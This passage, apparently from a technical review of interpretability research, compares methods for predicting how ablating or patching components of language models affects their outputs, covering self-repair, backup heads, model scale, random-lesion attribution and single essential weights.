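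The weights also partly predicted the strength of these connections. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the direction in which the first neurons write matches the direction that each later component reads. This match had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of γ but did not predict its sign.

Their evidence for a straight line is limited, because the test values lay between the fitted ones, where most smooth curves would also be close to a line. The responses levelled off beyond λ = −1. They also selected directions associated with words for truth and falsehood, so the results do not show how much self-repair overall follows the rule. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This does not refute Rushing and Nanda's estimate, because moving a neuron between two natural values probably changes the scale factor much less than replacing a whole head does.

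Parts of an undamaged model often work against each other. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, measured what each layer added on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, consecutive layers tended to oppose each other, with an average cosine of about −0.2 between the vectors they added. If two such vectors are equal in length, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. A layer's direct effect can therefore overstate its importance even in an undamaged model. But the researchers did not find this pattern in GPT-2, which does show self-repair, so it cannot be the only cause of self-repair.

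### Finding backups

In a well-studied test, a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to answer "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, three heads do much of the copying of the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the margin between the two names by only 0.28 from 2.57, because eight known backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

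Gong and colleagues asked which measures could identify these eight among the other 141 heads. They scored each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 by chance.

| Measure | State of the network | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one head | Intact | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | Intact | 0.650 |
| AtP* | Intact | 0.665 |
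| Gradient-based estimate | Three main heads removed | 0.767 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |

Conditional co-ablation, their own method, measures how much the effect of removing a head grows once the three main heads are gone:

growth = effect after the first lesion − effect in the intact network

Replacing the three main heads with 16 other sets of three that did similar damage lowered the average AUC to 0.40. The method was therefore detecting backups for particular heads, not just a general response to damage.

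The change in AtP* from before to after the first lesion did almost as well, with an AUC of 0.938. AtP*'s low score in the table therefore comes mainly from measuring only the intact network. But even the successful methods require making the first lesion, so they do not predict its effect from the intact network alone.

Gong and colleagues also proved that this can be unavoidable. A backup component and an irrelevant one can have the same activation and gradient, and removing either one alone can have no effect. The proof covers measurements of each component on its own. It does not rule out telling them apart by the weights that connect components, which Ahmad and colleagues used. On the same task, Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test followed their straight line, all with negative slopes.

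### Self-repair and model size

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used the task with two names to measure how self-repair changes with model size. They removed heads that help to retrieve the right name and divided the result into

H = D − R − B − N

H is the actual fall in the margin between the names, and D is the direct contribution of the removed heads. R is the compensation from suppression heads, which normally lower the score of the name the model is about to predict. B is the compensation from all other heads and feedforward layers, and N is the compensation from normalisation. Removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL gave a total compensation of 0.97, of which R was 0.32, B was 0.51 and N was 0.14.

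They then compared six Pythia models that had learned from the same data in the same order. They chose lesions with similar direct effects, and repeated them while holding the suppression heads and the main backup heads at their original values:

| Parameters | Direct loss (D) | Actual loss (H) | Actual loss with responses blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.728 |
| 1 billion | 0.795 | −0.226 | 0.815 |
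| 1.4 billion | 0.756 | −0.027 | 0.464 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.770 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.829 | 0.561 | 0.905 |
| 12 billion | 0.851 | 0.581 | 1.018 |

In the three smallest models, the direct effect predicted a substantial loss, but the margin increased slightly. In the largest model, about 68% of the predicted loss occurred. One reason is that suppression heads lowered the margin by about 1.1 in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so the largest model had less suppression to release. A correction for self-repair estimated on a small model would therefore underestimate the damage to a large one.

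The same trend appeared when Gupta and colleagues stored the heads' weights with 4 bits of precision instead of removing the heads. The share of the direct loss that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest, though not steadily.

These results come from one task with standard sentences and one trained model of each size. Pythia-6.9B recovered only about 32% of its direct loss, compared with 70% for Chinchilla. McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers from Chinchilla and used factual prompts, so the difference may not be due to the models.

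### Fitting a predictor to random lesions

Instead of estimating each effect from a gradient, an experimenter can damage a network many times at random and fit a predictor to the results. Shah, Ilyas and Madry call this component attribution in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024). For one input, the predictor is

predicted output = b + θ₁m₁ + θ₂m₂ + … + θₙmₙ

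where mᵢ is 1 if component i is intact and 0 if it is missing. The coefficient θᵢ estimates how much the component adds to the output. Functional Contribution Analysis passes a similar sum through a curve, but component attribution uses the sum itself. The appropriate test is to apply new random lesions and compare the predicted outputs with the actual ones. Shah and colleagues report that their method, COAR, is effective across several network designs, datasets and tasks. They also used its coefficients to edit models' behaviour without further training.

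The coefficients depend on how many components are missing in the lesions used for fitting. Suppose that two components back each other up, so the output is 1 if either is intact and 0 if both are missing. If each is missing with probability p, the best-fitting coefficient for each is p, and the predictions are:

| Components missing | Actual output | Fitted with p = 0.1 | Fitted with p = 0.5 | Fitted with p = 0.9 |
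|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1.01 | 1.25 | 1.81 |
| One | 1 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Both | 0 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

With p = 0.1, the predictor is accurate for mild damage but predicts almost none of the effect of losing both components. With p = 0.9, it predicts that effect well but greatly overestimates the intact output. A high correlation on new lesions therefore supports predictions only for lesions of a similar size.

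Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with a related method. They patched random sets of components and estimated each component's effect as the average effect of the sets that included it minus the average effect of the sets that did not. They showed that this estimate is unbiased if components do not interact, and that under a simple model of interaction its bias is proportional to p. In the example above, removing one component alone has no effect, so the whole coefficient is bias. Averaging the coefficient over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives 0.5, which is the component's Shapley value.

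### When one weight is essential

A fitted predictor can also miss a single essential weight. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu and colleagues found that deleting one of a language model's billions of weights could destroy its ability to generate text. They located such weights in a single run by looking for the exceptionally large activations the weights produce.

Ranking weights by size would not reliably identify important units. In small unregularised networks, Dixit and colleagues found almost no correlation between the size of a unit's weights and its importance. Multiplying each weight by its input, as Sanger did for connections to the output, works better because it takes large activations into account.

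Taylor estimates could easily fail in deep networks. Near a minimum of the training loss, the first derivative is close to zero for both essential and useless weights. The second derivative would identify an essential weight if small changes to it raised the loss sharply, but not if the loss stayed nearly flat until the weight was almost zero.

Patching could also fail because the large activation may be about the same on every prompt. Replacing it with its value from another prompt would then change almost nothing, even though setting it to zero would severely damage the network's performance.

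Random lesions would usually miss a single essential weight too. If an experimenter deletes 1% of the weights at random, the essential one has a 99% chance of remaining. Fitting a separate coefficient for each of billions of weights would require far too many lesions. A predictor for whole layers might identify the right layer but not the weight inside it.

### Comparing the predictors

The methods predict different kinds of damage, so their scores are not directly comparable:

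| Method | What it measures | Cost | Damage it predicts | Accuracy | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | Contribution to the output with other parts fixed | One run for all components | Removal without a response from later parts | Overstates the loss in most layers of Chinchilla 7B | Self-repair, early layers |
| Attribution patching | Change in activation times gradient | Two runs and one backward pass per pair of prompts | Replacing one component | AUC of 0.65 for backup heads | Saturated attention, cancellation |
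| AtP* | The same, with two corrections | Also about one backward pass per layer | Replacing one component | Misses fewer large effects, AUC of 0.67 for backup heads | Inactive backups |
| Optimal Brain Damage | Second derivative times squared weight | Second derivatives for all weights | Deleting a few unimportant weights after training | Not comparable with the scores in this column | Large or combined deletions |
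| Graded shifts | Responses to changes of several sizes | Several runs per component | Partial loss of one signal | R² of 0.65 to 0.91 | Changes outside the normal range |
| Component attribution | Average effect in random lesions | Many damaged runs | Similar random lesions | Effective across several designs and tasks | Redundant parts, lesions of other sizes |
| Conditional co-ablation | Growth in an effect after a first lesion | Two runs per component, plus two | A further lesion after the first | AUC of 0.94 for backup heads | Requires a known first lesion |

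For searches through many components, Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking all of them with attribution patching, which takes little compute, and then actually patching those at the top. This quickly exposes components that the estimate wrongly ranked high, but not important ones that it ranked low. To check for those, the experimenter patches random sets of the remaining components and calculates an upper limit on how large a missed effect could be. That limit applies to components patched one at a time, so two components that compensate for each other could both fall below it.
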